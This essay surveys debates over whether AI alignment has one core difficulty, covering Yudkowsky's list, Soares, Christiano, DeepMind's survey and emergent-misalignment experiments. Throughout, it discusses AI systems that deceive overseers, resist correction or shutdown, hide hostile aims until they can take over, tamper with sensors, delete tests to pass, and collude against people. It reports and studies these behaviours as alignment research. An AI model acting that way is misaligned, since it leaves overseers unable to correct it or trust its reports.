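The machine has to learn its target because nobody can write it down. Developers would have to define mathematically which human it should serve, and a shortcut such as "whoever has access to this terminal" would give the machine a reason to seize the terminal and become its own master. Programmers can't write a formula for a cat either, but they can train a cat detector. A person's preferences are harder to learn than the look of a cat, because people want very different things in different circumstances and observing them at one moment can't reveal everything they want. The machine also has to learn how to act, which involves far more possibilities than choosing a label. According to the essay, it can't learn all this by watching, so it has to try things and observe the results.

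A machine that learns by acting therefore has to be competent before it fully understands what people want, and perhaps before it cares. Learned systems are also fragile, and engineers normally cope by deploying a system, noticing what goes wrong and patching it. This works because people are the most powerful agents around and can clean up afterwards. A sufficiently competent machine can interfere with the patching ("competence naturally interferes with correction", in the essay's words), so errors that developers would once have fixed can become catastrophic.

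The title mentions reinforcement learning because its theory is full of discouraging results. In some environments, a learner that explores enough to guarantee the best long-run behaviour will make catastrophic mistakes. People mostly avoid such mistakes because pain and disgust keep them away from sharp things and poisons. Developers will select AI systems for instincts that keep the systems running and useful, but those instincts won't necessarily protect anyone else.

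This difficulty can be the core of alignment only if it affects every approach, and the essay considers several. Developers could reward good steps in a system's reasoning as well as good results, but rewarding both would tend to produce a system that still cheats on the results while its reasoning looks virtuous. They could build agents whose thoughts people can read, but a competent agent with bad aims benefits from being unreadable. If developers catch an agent discovering this, they can return to an earlier version and hope the next attempt doesn't discover it, but that is a milder form of training against a detector (item 27). The essay offers some hope for agents that are cautious about anything they haven't tried. It also suggests that systems trained only to predict would probably seldom interfere with their own training, but sets them aside as much less useful.

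If purely predictive systems were useful enough, a plan could avoid the supposed core. So whether the core blocks every worthwhile plan depends on how powerful a system people need, just as several of Yudkowsky's items depend on the need for a pivotal act.

The order of learning is also open to doubt, because developers train language models first to predict an enormous amount of human writing and only later to act. A model can therefore know a lot about what people want before it can resist anyone. One reader made the related point that language models can use ordinary words to pick out things nobody could define in a formula. The reply was that reinforcement learning may then shift the model's use of those words towards whatever earns reward. A model can also know what people want without caring about it, so a narrower timing problem remains, in which a model becomes able to resist correction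 before it cares about the right things.

The commenter who objected that there are several core problems could find some support in the essay's own argument, which depends on three claims: the target is too complicated to write down, machines learn it unreliably, and competent machines resist correction. If people could write the target down, a machine would have much less to learn. If learning were reliable, developers would have little to correct, and if competent machines accepted correction, developers could keep fixing their mistakes. Major progress on any one of these problems would greatly reduce the danger, but they require quite different research.

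### Minds with no place for a goal

Soares describes a different core in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition...”* (2023). He has long held that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing powerful thinking at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. Some readers took him to mean that an AI would have a slot for its goal, and that developers mainly had to put the right goal into it.

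Soares expects the first artificial minds to have no such slot. They will be a tangle of makeshift parts, and their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts as they reflect. An AI might have one habit of finishing tasks quickly, another of asking permission and a third of avoiding blame. Even someone who knew all of these habits might not be able to predict which would dominate after the AI had spent a year thinking about itself. Soares does expect a full superintelligence to have organised itself around a particular goal, but by then it won't let anyone change that goal.

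This complicates the picture from his 2022 essay, in which the goal is a free parameter. Developers would have to set such a parameter correctly and keep it set, but if the AI is a tangle, they have to build a different kind of mind. Soares thinks this requires a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to reach unless they deliberately favour approaches that are easier to understand and aim. He also doesn't think that training an AI to care a little about diamonds would solve his diamond problem, because it might only add one more part to the tangle.

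Soares says he meant the essay to explain his claim, not to argue for it. A commenter replied that an AI whose parts mostly favoured some aim might or might not end up pursuing it, and saw no strong reason to expect either. Soares answered that someone could perhaps be 90 percent confident of a claim like his, but he doubted that anyone could reach 99.9 percent. He said his own high confidence in disaster comes from its "disjunctive nature", meaning that any of several different failures would be enough to cause it, so even his pessimism does not rest on a single core.

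### The gap between Before and After

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose another core difficulty, the gap between Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed in killing everyone if it tried. They call this gap the "greatest and most central difficulty" in aligning a superintelligence (quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

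*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains the gap using the example of a co-worker called Bob. Before making Bob dictator of a country, someone could test him as mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up, so the test would be a poor guide to what he would do with an army. Developers could similarly trick a weaker AI into believing it had a chance to take over. But an AI they can trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, and hearing about a weapon is different from having built it. Developers could also study the AI's thinking and predict how it would change, but their theory would be untested in the conditions that matter.

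A sceptic might say that the gap only makes failures final and does not cause them. Yudkowsky partly separates the two himself in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). He distinguishes "fundamental obstacles", such as developers not getting what they train for, from "Murphian curses", which are conditions that make any engineering project prone to disaster. These curses include novelty, speed, narrow margins and having only one try.

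Two of his examples from spaceflight show the difference. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in November 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. The lander's distance from Earth did not cause the mistake, but it prevented anyone from fixing the antenna in person. NASA lost Mars Observer after an 11-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity, so the difference between the tests and the real flight helped cause the failure.

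The gap therefore combines a change of conditions, which can cause mistakes, with irreversibility, which makes them final. If a design had reliably passed its last test, a single irreversible launch into exactly the same conditions would probably go well.

Even changed conditions may not fully explain why alignment fails. If Bob is thoroughly honest, giving him an army won't necessarily make him a tyrant. If he had always wanted to be one, the army lets him act on that aim but doesn't explain where it came from. For an AI, the explanation could be a flawed reward, a goal that generalized badly, or a tangle that resolved badly. Changed conditions therefore explain the failure only in combination with at least one of the other candidates.

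*A non-review* objects that there may be no clear Before and After, because AI systems improve continuously and their skills pass the human level at different times. A participant in its discussion extends the example of Bob to many generations of Bobs, who become interns, managers, mayors and provincial governors, with real power at each stage. It would be strange if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. People should therefore see increasingly large failures, and if disaster came anyway, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

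Defenders of the gap reply that even if developers cross it gradually, they still have to generalize from AIs that could not take over to AIs that could. Another participant gives a case in which gradual progress doesn't help much. Suppose AIs above capability level X can reliably hide hostile aims, but takeover is possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could catch and study hostile AIs only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The AIs they caught might also differ in important ways from those that escaped notice.

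If X is close to Y, or if AIs never learn to hide their aims reliably, the many generations of Bobs are much better evidence. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks, who criticizes how Yudkowsky presents the single critical try, agrees with another commenter that the disagreement is quantitative. Marks expects preparation with weaker AIs to make catastrophe substantially less likely, and thinks Yudkowsky's historical examples don't settle how much it will help. He seems right about the examples, because the Mars Observer shows that good tests can miss a fatal fault but not how often they do.

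*Giving AIs safe motivations* starts from nearly the same difficulty as the book: nobody can safely and directly test how an AI will respond to a chance to go rogue. It names five problems that make this worse: evaluating behaviour accurately, getting good behaviour in training and testing, limited access to data, AIs that work against their overseers, and AI reasoning that people can't read. It addresses each in turn and emphasizes how much developers could achieve by studying AI behaviour seriously, especially with a lot of help from AI labour. So people can agree that there is one fundamental problem and still divide the work on it.

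### The candidates compared

The table shows which of six items from Yudkowsky's list each candidate would explain. It uses the narrower version of distribution shift, in which values learned in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones.

| Item | Distribution shift | Competence before correction | Minds that cannot be aimed | Gap between Before and After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14: takeover becomes a real option | Partly: the option is new | Partly: competence brings power to resist | No | Yes: nearly the same claim |
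| 16: goals differ from the training objective | Yes: goals that match in training come apart later | No: a separate, additional difficulty | Yes: training leaves a tangle | Makes it final |
| 18: an AI can earn reward by deception | Partly: some cheating is possible only in new situations | Yes: the AI interferes with its own training | No | Makes it final |
| 23: corrigibility | Partly: willingness to shut down may not carry over | Yes: nearly the same claim | Partly: accepting correction is one thing to aim at | Makes it final |
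| 27: training against a detector | No | Partly: an AI gains by being unreadable | No | Makes it final |
| 28: plans people cannot check | No | Partly: people want solutions they did not expect | No | Makes it final |

None of the candidates explains all six items. Competence before correction explains the most, but *The hard core of alignment* says its argument does not depend on item 16, because even a system that pursued its reward exactly as intended would have reason to seize control of the reward. By contrast, the idea that minds can't be aimed explains item 16 well but doesn't explain item 18 at all, since developers might aim an AI perfectly at a flawed reward.

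Broader versions of the candidates would fill more cells. For example, the trainees' final version of distribution shift included extreme optimization. It would therefore partly cover item 27, because a detector is a proxy that stops working when developers optimize against it too hard. But item 28 would still not be fully explained, because people can fail to understand a plan even when the AI that made it has the right goal and accepts correction.

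### One difficulty under several names?

The candidates resemble one another. In all of them, developers can shape or correct an AI only while it is fairly weak, and they need the result to hold when it is strong. Some are nearly identical, such as the pointers problem and Soares's claim about aiming, which both concern directing an AI at anything at all and use the example of an AI that maximizes diamond. *The hard core of alignment* includes distribution shift as one of the reasons learning is fragile.

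This resemblance would be stronger evidence of a single core if the writers had worked independently. Yudkowsky and Soares are long-standing colleagues who wrote a book together. The trainees discussed the diamond problem and the sharp left turn, and *The hard core of alignment* cites Yudkowsky's list and the single critical try. People who have read the same essays may describe a difficulty in similar ways even if those essays are wrong.

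A better test is to imagine solving one candidate and see what happens to the others. Suppose developers could make even a superintelligence accept correction. That would remove most of the timing problem, and it would make the gap much less frightening because many mistakes After would no longer be final. But the AI's values might still fail to carry over, and developers would have to keep correcting them. Suppose instead that developers could give an AI any goal they can describe and be sure the AI would keep it. That would solve the problem of aiming and most of distribution shift, but developers would still need to describe a goal worth having. According to *The hard core of alignment*, such a goal is too complicated to write down. Being able to restore the world from a saved copy would remove irreversibility and leave the other candidates in place, though developers could then work on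 them by trial and error.

The candidates are different problems, since their solutions differ. Soares could reply that developers have to aim an AI at accepting correction, so aiming comes first. That is a fair point if the only way to get a corrigible AI is to give it the goal of being corrigible. It wouldn't apply to a system that was safe for some other reason, such as being trained only to predict.

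The writers largely agree about how the disaster would unfold, but disagree about which part of it is fundamental, and so about where a solution would help most. The trainees, who set out to find the core together, decided that their collection of framings was more valuable than their final choice. The proposals are closer to having no agreed core than to describing one core under many names, though they overlap too much to count as a dozen separate problems.

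### When a core is too broad to be useful

Anyone can find a core by defining it broadly enough. "Getting the AI to do the right thing in every situation that matters" covers every technical item on Yudkowsky's list, but it only restates the problem. The trainees' final version of distribution shift comes close to doing the same, because an AI that robustly pursued the right goal in unfamiliar situations and under extreme optimization would be an aligned AI.

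*The hard core of alignment* warns that a complete problem, one to which all the others reduce, may not be illuminating. It gives the example of brain scanning. A method for scanning and running a person's brain would solve alignment as the essay defines it. The essay argues that a machine aligned with someone who wanted to be scanned would, in turn, presumably invent the scanner and use it. Each problem therefore roughly reduces to the other, but this doesn't tell an AI developer what to do next, because neuroscientists can't build the scanner either.

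A useful core should predict that some failures will occur and others will not, or that a popular method will fail for a stated reason. By this standard, the gap between Before and After is rather weak on its own. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to space probes, wars and new companies, so while it is a good argument for caution, it is too broad to be much help in predicting what will go wrong inside an AI. Soares's tangle is more specific, since it predicts that training an AI to care about something will not reliably determine what it cares about after long reflection. To test this properly, researchers would need an AI that reflects on itself at length.

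Competence before correction makes predictions that researchers can test sooner. If it is right, systems trained to act over long periods should interfere with their training more than equally knowledgeable systems trained only to predict, and the difference should grow with competence. It would count against the proposal if both kinds of system interfered equally, or if interference became rarer as competence grew. The essay's author would have liked to reduce the core to an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety, but suspects that making the problem fully formal may be nearly as hard as solving it.

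## What happens when the list is answered item by item?

Two weeks after Yudkowsky posted his list, Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument. It treats Yudkowsky's items as claims that people can accept or reject one at a time.

Christiano agrees with substantial parts of the list. He thinks AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, and that this might look like a sudden coup. He accepts that developers probably can't build any reward into a real system that they would be happy for an arbitrarily clever AI to maximize. He also accepts that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its motives, because good behaviour protects its influence. He therefore treats the problems as separable while still considering them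 real and serious.

The first disagreement is about what people can learn before the first critical try. Christiano says researchers can already work on problems including toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that existing tools don't meet, and open theoretical questions. But companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to do this work. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. On this view, researchers could work on the problems one at a time if their employers let them.

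He responds similarly to the drastic shift described in item 12, since he expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. A respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* objected similarly to item 10, asking why anyone would rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions instead of training for it there. Training under those conditions works only if mistakes are survivable, which is the point of item 10.

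*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong essay from April 2026, regraded the list and mostly sided with Christiano. It points out that the alignment methods used on GPT-3 didn't have to work on GPT-5.4, since developers only had to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model. It also says Christiano made a good forecast when he expected AI systems to take on impressive projects by training on small tasks with quick feedback, then combining those skills in large collaborations with people. Yudkowsky had assumed in item 11 that an AI would have to leap from safe practice to something like building nanotechnology.

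A commenter on the essay objected that small steps may not protect developers who keep making an opponent more intelligent and rely on it not to do anything drastic before they have updated their defences. Christiano's forecast is good evidence about how companies build AI, but weaker evidence that a correction made at one step will still work several steps later, as separability requires.

### Solving deception first

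Christiano's argument about deception is the most direct defence of solving problems one at a time. He thinks it hardly matters if unsolved deception hides the later problems described in item 13, because failing to solve deception would be fatal anyway, and people who solve it can move on to the rest.

In symbols:

P(all solved) = P(deception solved) × P(the rest solved | deception solved)

The equation is correct, but hiding the later problems could reduce the last term, because researchers would start on them later. Suppose deception takes six years to solve, the other problems take five, and somebody will run a lethal system in ten years. If researchers could see all the problems from the start, they could work on them in parallel and finish in six years. If they had to solve deception first, they would need eleven years and finish a year after the lethal system was run. The order would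 matter little if there were enough time to solve the problems one after another.

Christiano has a partial answer, since he expects AI to speed up alignment research a great deal by the time it doubles the pace of AI research in general. This speedup would shorten both jobs but also bring the deadline closer. A reviewer of his reply doubts that the two kinds of research will speed up equally, because a goal for AI research may be much easier to specify, and so to train a system on, than a goal for alignment research.

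The argument also assumes that people will know when they have solved deception. A partial fix might make deception rarer and harder to detect, as Yudkowsky predicts in item 27 for training against a detector. Researchers would then move on to the later problems while the system was still hiding some of those problems from them.

Christiano thinks researchers can avoid this by studying deception in advance, in weaker systems. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* otherwise favours him, but says he missed that Yudkowsky had already conceded in item 13 that people might provoke late problems early. The remaining disagreement is about foresight. Deception is easy to name, so researchers know roughly what to provoke, but they can't know this for a problem nobody has thought of. Solving deception would help with an unforeseen problem only if that problem appeared while it was still survivable.

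### Arguments that need two steps

Christiano says that some of Yudkowsky's arguments combine two claims and fail if either is false. His example is item 35, in which Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs will probably act as one agent even if people try to set them against each other. Christiano replies that realistic plans for doing this don't depend on what the AIs want. Developers would use training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals, and would keep whichever version did this best.

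To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs to show both that AIs would cooperate against people and that training couldn't select for useful criticism even if they did. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky switches between the two claims, which hides the structure of the argument. If the claims were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 49 percent chance that both were true.

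But the two claims may not be independent. The reviewer imagines an AI that criticizes its rivals honestly almost all the time, then at one critical moment helps persuade a person to release a dangerous system. Further training might fix this, but by then it would be too late. Here, cooperation between the AIs is also why selection fails. The example depends on item 3, because with unlimited retries the developers could select against the AI that had betrayed them.

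Christiano makes a related complaint about how Yudkowsky dismisses research. He argues that showing one version of a technique fails doesn't show that every version will, since future researchers can choose the details. In item 27, for instance, Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to train a system against an interpretability tool, but people could use the tool to investigate a system without training against it. Christiano also treats MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as weak evidence that none exists, because society has put very little effort into the problem and he thinks MIRI would also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

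He also disagrees with item 30, which says that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world. He says that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives the recent example of AI models that are much better than its author at looking for security flaws in software, though the author could still understand everything they do if they explained it. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky is concerned with a system that is trying to fool the person checking. The example shows that people can check the work of a more capable system that is helping them, but it leaves open whether they could do so if the system were trying to fool them.

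### Ten difficulties from another list

In item 41, Yudkowsky suggests that nobody else could have written his list. Christiano answers with a report by the Alignment Research Center on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. For example, an AI guarding a building might know that a thief has taped a photograph over a security camera. The building's owners would want the AI to tell them, even though the camera's picture looks normal.

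Christiano says the report describes at least ten difficulties "of the same type and severity" as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. He gives ten examples in a footnote and thinks that about half overlap with the list. The table is one attempt to match his examples to the list.

| Difficulty in Christiano's footnote | Closest of Yudkowsky's items |
|---|---|
| If a goal depends on sensor readings, an AI can satisfy it by tampering with the sensors | 19 |
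| The tampering may be too unfamiliar for people to recognize, even after long study | 28, 29 |
| Opaque models may outperform human-style science, so even a helpful AI may know things people don't | 33, in part |
| An AI trained on human judgements learns the errors in them | 20 |
| Even if the training examples contain no errors, an AI that understands people can simply predict their answers | None |
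| Even an AI with no model of people may find it easier to learn what they would say than to translate its own concepts | None |
| Most known methods for training an AI to answer hard questions stop at those people could answer with more computing power | None |
| Nobody has designed a training game in which honesty is dependably the easiest strategy | None |
| Some harmful actions have no consequences that people can recognize for many years | 29 |
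| Penalizing slow thinking may not produce honesty if the AI searches internally for its own way of answering | None, though 16 is related |

Biologists can estimate a total from two overlapping samples. If they mark 20 fish in a lake, later catch 10 and find marks on 5, they infer that about half the fish have marks and that the lake holds about 40. The same calculation for the two lists gives 20 × 10 / 5, or about 40 technical difficulties. The estimate is very rough. Christiano wrote his examples off the top of his head, and he and Yudkowsky had been arguing for years, which probably made their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Still, it suggests that Yudkowsky's list is far from complete, and that refuting all of it would not show that AI is safe.

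The 40 difficulties aren't necessarily separate problems. When a reader asked why the report had no simple list of difficulties, Christiano explained that it is about one central problem, which it states at the start before going through possible solutions and their flaws. Most of the difficulties are therefore ways a solution can fail, and their number depends partly on how many solutions people have tried.

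The fourth, fifth and sixth rows of the table show how this happens. Suppose developers worry that an AI will learn the errors in human judgements, so they remove every error from the training examples. The AI can still learn to predict what people would say. If they also start it without a model of people, it may build one, because that is easier than learning to translate what it knows into human concepts. These are three difficulties, but in each the AI ends up telling people what they would believe instead of what it knows.

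Christiano's footnote therefore supports the claim that a single problem can produce a long list, but it gives less support to the idea that alignment as a whole has one core difficulty. A complete solution to that single problem would presumably deal with all ten difficulties, but it would leave at least items 23 and 24 unsolved, because an AI could truthfully report that it was going to resist being shut down.

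### How eight DeepMind researchers graded the list

In its survey, DeepMind asked eight respondents for their opinion of all 43 items. The team named the items with the most agreement, disagreement and controversy, which together make up 29 of the 43.

| | Items 1–9 | Items 10–36 | Items 37–43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 1, 2, 8 | 14, 16, 18, 23, 28, 36 | None |
| Most disagreement | 6 | 24 | 39, 42 |
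| Most controversial | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 13, 15, 17, 21, 22, 30, 32, 33, 35 | 38, 41, 43 |

The researchers largely accepted that training on a good objective doesn't guarantee a matching goal (item 16), that rewards are an unreliable guide to what people want (item 18), and that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals effectively (item 23). But they were divided on items 21 and 22, which contain the sharp left turn argument. One thought "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment, though Yudkowsky says in item 22 that there isn't one. Another mostly disagreed with item 12 because it seemed to rely on a sharp left turn, which that researcher thought unlikely. As a group, they accepted several of the problems more readily than the explanation that is supposed to connect them.

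The survey's published tables don't show whether individuals answered this way. They sort the answers to each item from agreement to disagreement, so a column doesn't follow one person. Suppose four of the eight accept item 21 and four accept item 15. The tables would look the same whether these were the same four people, which would suggest that the two opinions go together, or two groups with no overlap.

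The survey also used a single score for whether respondents agreed with a statement and whether they agreed about how much it matters. One respondent called item 14 "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar problems before the first critical try. Several mostly agreed with item 26, which says that catching a model planning to kill people doesn't enable anyone to build a stronger model that has no such plans. But one added that such a discovery would massively change the situation, and another hoped to use interpretability to avoid creating the hostile model. These answers count as agreement with Yudkowsky, although the people who gave them reject much of his conclusion. The team acknowledged that it should have collected two scores.

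Even a widely accepted item can become controversial. In item 8, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can solve the problems developers care about will also easily solve problems they don't want it to solve. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says this "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular tasks, and the models improve at those tasks much faster than at others. Developers might therefore train a model to be unusually good at alignment work, such as spotting other models that cheat.

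Commenters disputed this. One argued that companies can push a single skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that each new generation of models improves at nearly everything, so models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers. Another thought the latest training had generalized less than expected. The disagreement affects more than item 8, because several of Christiano's answers depend on AI becoming useful for research before it becomes dangerous.

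### Can people choose what an AI cares about?

One of the more productive exchanges about a single item is in the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In item 19, Yudkowsky says there is no known way to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system care about particular things in the world. A critic replied that this kind of caring develops whenever a child grows up. The human genome can't refer to dogs or friends directly, and the brain learns from fairly crude reward signals, yet people come to care about dogs and friends, not merely about seeing them. These attachments also survive big changes in how people understand the world, since children still like animals after learning that animals are made of cells, and physicists still love their families.

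The reply was that the critic had shown something easier than what developers need. Human development produces minds that care about the outside world, and it fairly predictably makes them care about certain kinds of things in it. But developers have to choose what an AI cares about. Nobody has shown that the process that makes children love dogs could make them care just as much about cheese wheels, or about accepting correction. The critic agreed at least that predicting what a process will produce is different from steering it, and asked whether that difference was the point.

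The exchange refutes a strong version of item 19, that learning from rewards can't lead to caring about the world at all. It doesn't refute a weaker version, that developers don't know how to choose what a system will care about. The argument resumed in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. One participant observed that earlier models had deleted a program's tests to get a passing result more often, and that developers had made this less common. The participant concluded that developers apparently have some influence over whether a model pursues the real result or only the appearance of one. A pessimist replied that nobody knows what current models care about or has a reliable way to steer it. The first participant agreed, but said these points belonged under items 25 and 17, not item 19.

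Answering item 19 on its own showed that much of it restates other items. This result is useful because it reduces the number of problems without anyone having to propose a core difficulty.

### Do the disagreements have only a few sources?

Twenty-seven disagreements might come from two or three underlying ones. The reviewer, whose sympathies are closer to Yudkowsky's, traces Christiano's disagreements to three sources. The first is takeoff speed, or how suddenly AI becomes powerful. The second is whether developers can make AI safe by improving the methods they already use. The third is the standard of argument, since Christiano often says that a claim may be true but that Yudkowsky is far too confident in it.

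The reviewer attributes eight disagreements to takeoff speed, nine to existing methods and eleven to standards of argument. Five are attributed to two sources, so the three sources cover 23 of the 27 disagreements. Takeoff speed plausibly explains a lot. If AI improves gradually, researchers will spend years with systems similar to the dangerous ones, which makes experiments more informative and a pivotal act less necessary. But the reviewer doesn't attribute the other four disagreements to any source, and two of them, about deception and the ten extra difficulties, are among the most relevant to how many problems there are.

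Much of the disagreement about existing methods concerns a different kind of separability, whether people can check an AI's work in pieces. Christiano hopes to break large tasks into small steps that people can check, as mathematicians check a proof line by line. The reviewer doubts that general reasoning can be divided this way. To follow a complicated informal argument, people may have to learn a new way of thinking about its subject, and they can't learn that from a small piece of the argument. If so, developers might be unable to supervise an AI's work piece by piece even if they could solve each alignment problem separately.

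The standard of argument isn't a technical problem. Someone could agree with Christiano that Yudkowsky is overconfident and still expect disaster. The reviewer's reason is that something a rocket's designers overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more efficient. The reviewer's categories don't fit Yudkowsky perfectly. The review groups him with people who hope to solve alignment on paper before building anything, but he objected that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work either, and that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before trying again.

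The DeepMind team also reduced its disagreements to a shorter list. From the 16 most controversial items it extracted seven questions:

- How powerful does a system or plan have to be to save the world?
- Is global cooperation so difficult that it would need powerful new technology from AGI?
- Will developers know how capable their models are?
- Will capabilities increase smoothly?
- Will AI be able to help with alignment or cooperation before it is capable of advanced deception?
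- How strongly does training pull systems towards choosing whatever actions best achieve their goals?
- How much more does an aligned AGI cost than an unaligned one?

The survey's organizer later reviewed four of the seven questions, and the evidence on them had come from quite different sources. Public concern about AI had made cooperation look somewhat more likely, while language models had turned out to pursue goals less single-mindedly than expected of systems with their abilities. So the seven questions don't appear to reduce to a single one, though progress on some would help with others.

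In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for common sources of disagreement among a broader group. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics and 9 percent safety researchers. He describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

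The evidence that this explains the whole dispute is weak. Field's diagram of the two worldviews includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another. It also shows only five of the nine beliefs he asked about, chosen because they had the strongest correlations. The groups also overlap, since at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 percent agreed) and that such risks are overstated (43 percent agreed).

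Many of the respondents also hadn't considered the arguments on Yudkowsky's list. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was also weak and doesn't show that learning the concept changed anyone's mind. When Field gave people one of four short readings, their opinions barely moved, and an article about danger from AI had about the same effect as one that didn't mention AGI. Only about 10 percent of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he had attended. The survey is therefore better evidence of how AI experts in general react to the topic than of why people who know the list well disagree.

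Finding a few sources of disagreement wouldn't settle how many problems there are. Two doctors may disagree about ten patients only because one trusts a certain blood test and the other doesn't, but the patients could still have ten different diseases.

### What separate answers can miss

Pessimists can object that each answer may sound reasonable on its own and still miss what the items have in common. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares safety techniques to defences against a very intelligent thief. A homeowner can build a wall, which the thief climbs, and then bury a chest of fake gold with a tracker inside. Each trick may work for a while, but the thief learns from every attempt, and the homeowner is also making the thief more intelligent.

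The objection is strongest where several answers depend on the same thing. In the comments from DeepMind's researchers, interpretability is at least part of the answer to items 11, 17, 26 and 31. For example, it might show which goals a system has learned or reveal deception that its behaviour conceals. But if Yudkowsky is right about interpretability in items 25 and 27, all four answers become weaker. The answer to item 26 is especially vulnerable, because using interpretability to keep a hostile system from developing could easily involve the kind of training Yudkowsky warns about in item 27. In defence, one respondent said that such training might produce an aligned model or a deceptive one, and that nobody knows which.

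Christiano's answers similarly depend on gradual progress. By the reviewer's count, a sudden jump in capabilities would weaken eight of his disagreements. So anyone counting the list's dangers or the successful replies to them should check for overlap, since several replies may rely on the same assumption.

The objection doesn't work against every answer. A jump in capabilities wouldn't fix an argument that confuses two claims, as Christiano says item 35 does. Nor would it prove that no formula exists because MIRI failed to find one, or that every version of a technique must fail because one did. Some items also have little in common beyond their audience. *On AGI Ruin*, in which Mowshowitz responds to the claims individually and also tries to organize them into a coherent whole, notes that Yudkowsky is partly answering particular bad excuses that people give. Items that answer those excuses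 can be addressed individually without missing much.

Pessimists also have to say what the common factor is. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* criticises Yudkowsky's arguments for relying on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". If the common factor is an AI intelligent enough to get past any safeguard, people need to know how intelligent that is and how much alignment research weaker systems can do first. The commenter who wrote about the thief concedes that temporary defences let people get useful work out of a system for longer, and that studying them is worthwhile if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

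A full reply to the list would have to show that the separate answers work together in one system as it becomes more capable. Christiano doesn't claim to have shown this. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no existing plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification.

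## Do the failures seen in today's models come together or separately?

Nobody can yet test whether separate answers to Yudkowsky's items would work together in a superintelligence, but researchers can deliberately cause one failure in a current model and check whether others follow. Many have done this since early 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained into one narrow bad behavior also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

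*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by insecure code with no warning. Afterward, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers changed the prompts to suggest a coding task, the rate rose to 65 percent.

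Two controls narrowed down the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on apparent malice, since a teacher has an innocent reason to want insecure code. They published a later version of the study in *Nature* in January 2026.

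The 20 percent figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

### A cast of bad characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside the model. They first showed that it also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, while right answers to the same questions did not. They used a strict measure, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent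 to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. Of the 2.1 million features it found, they shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then turned each one up or down and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

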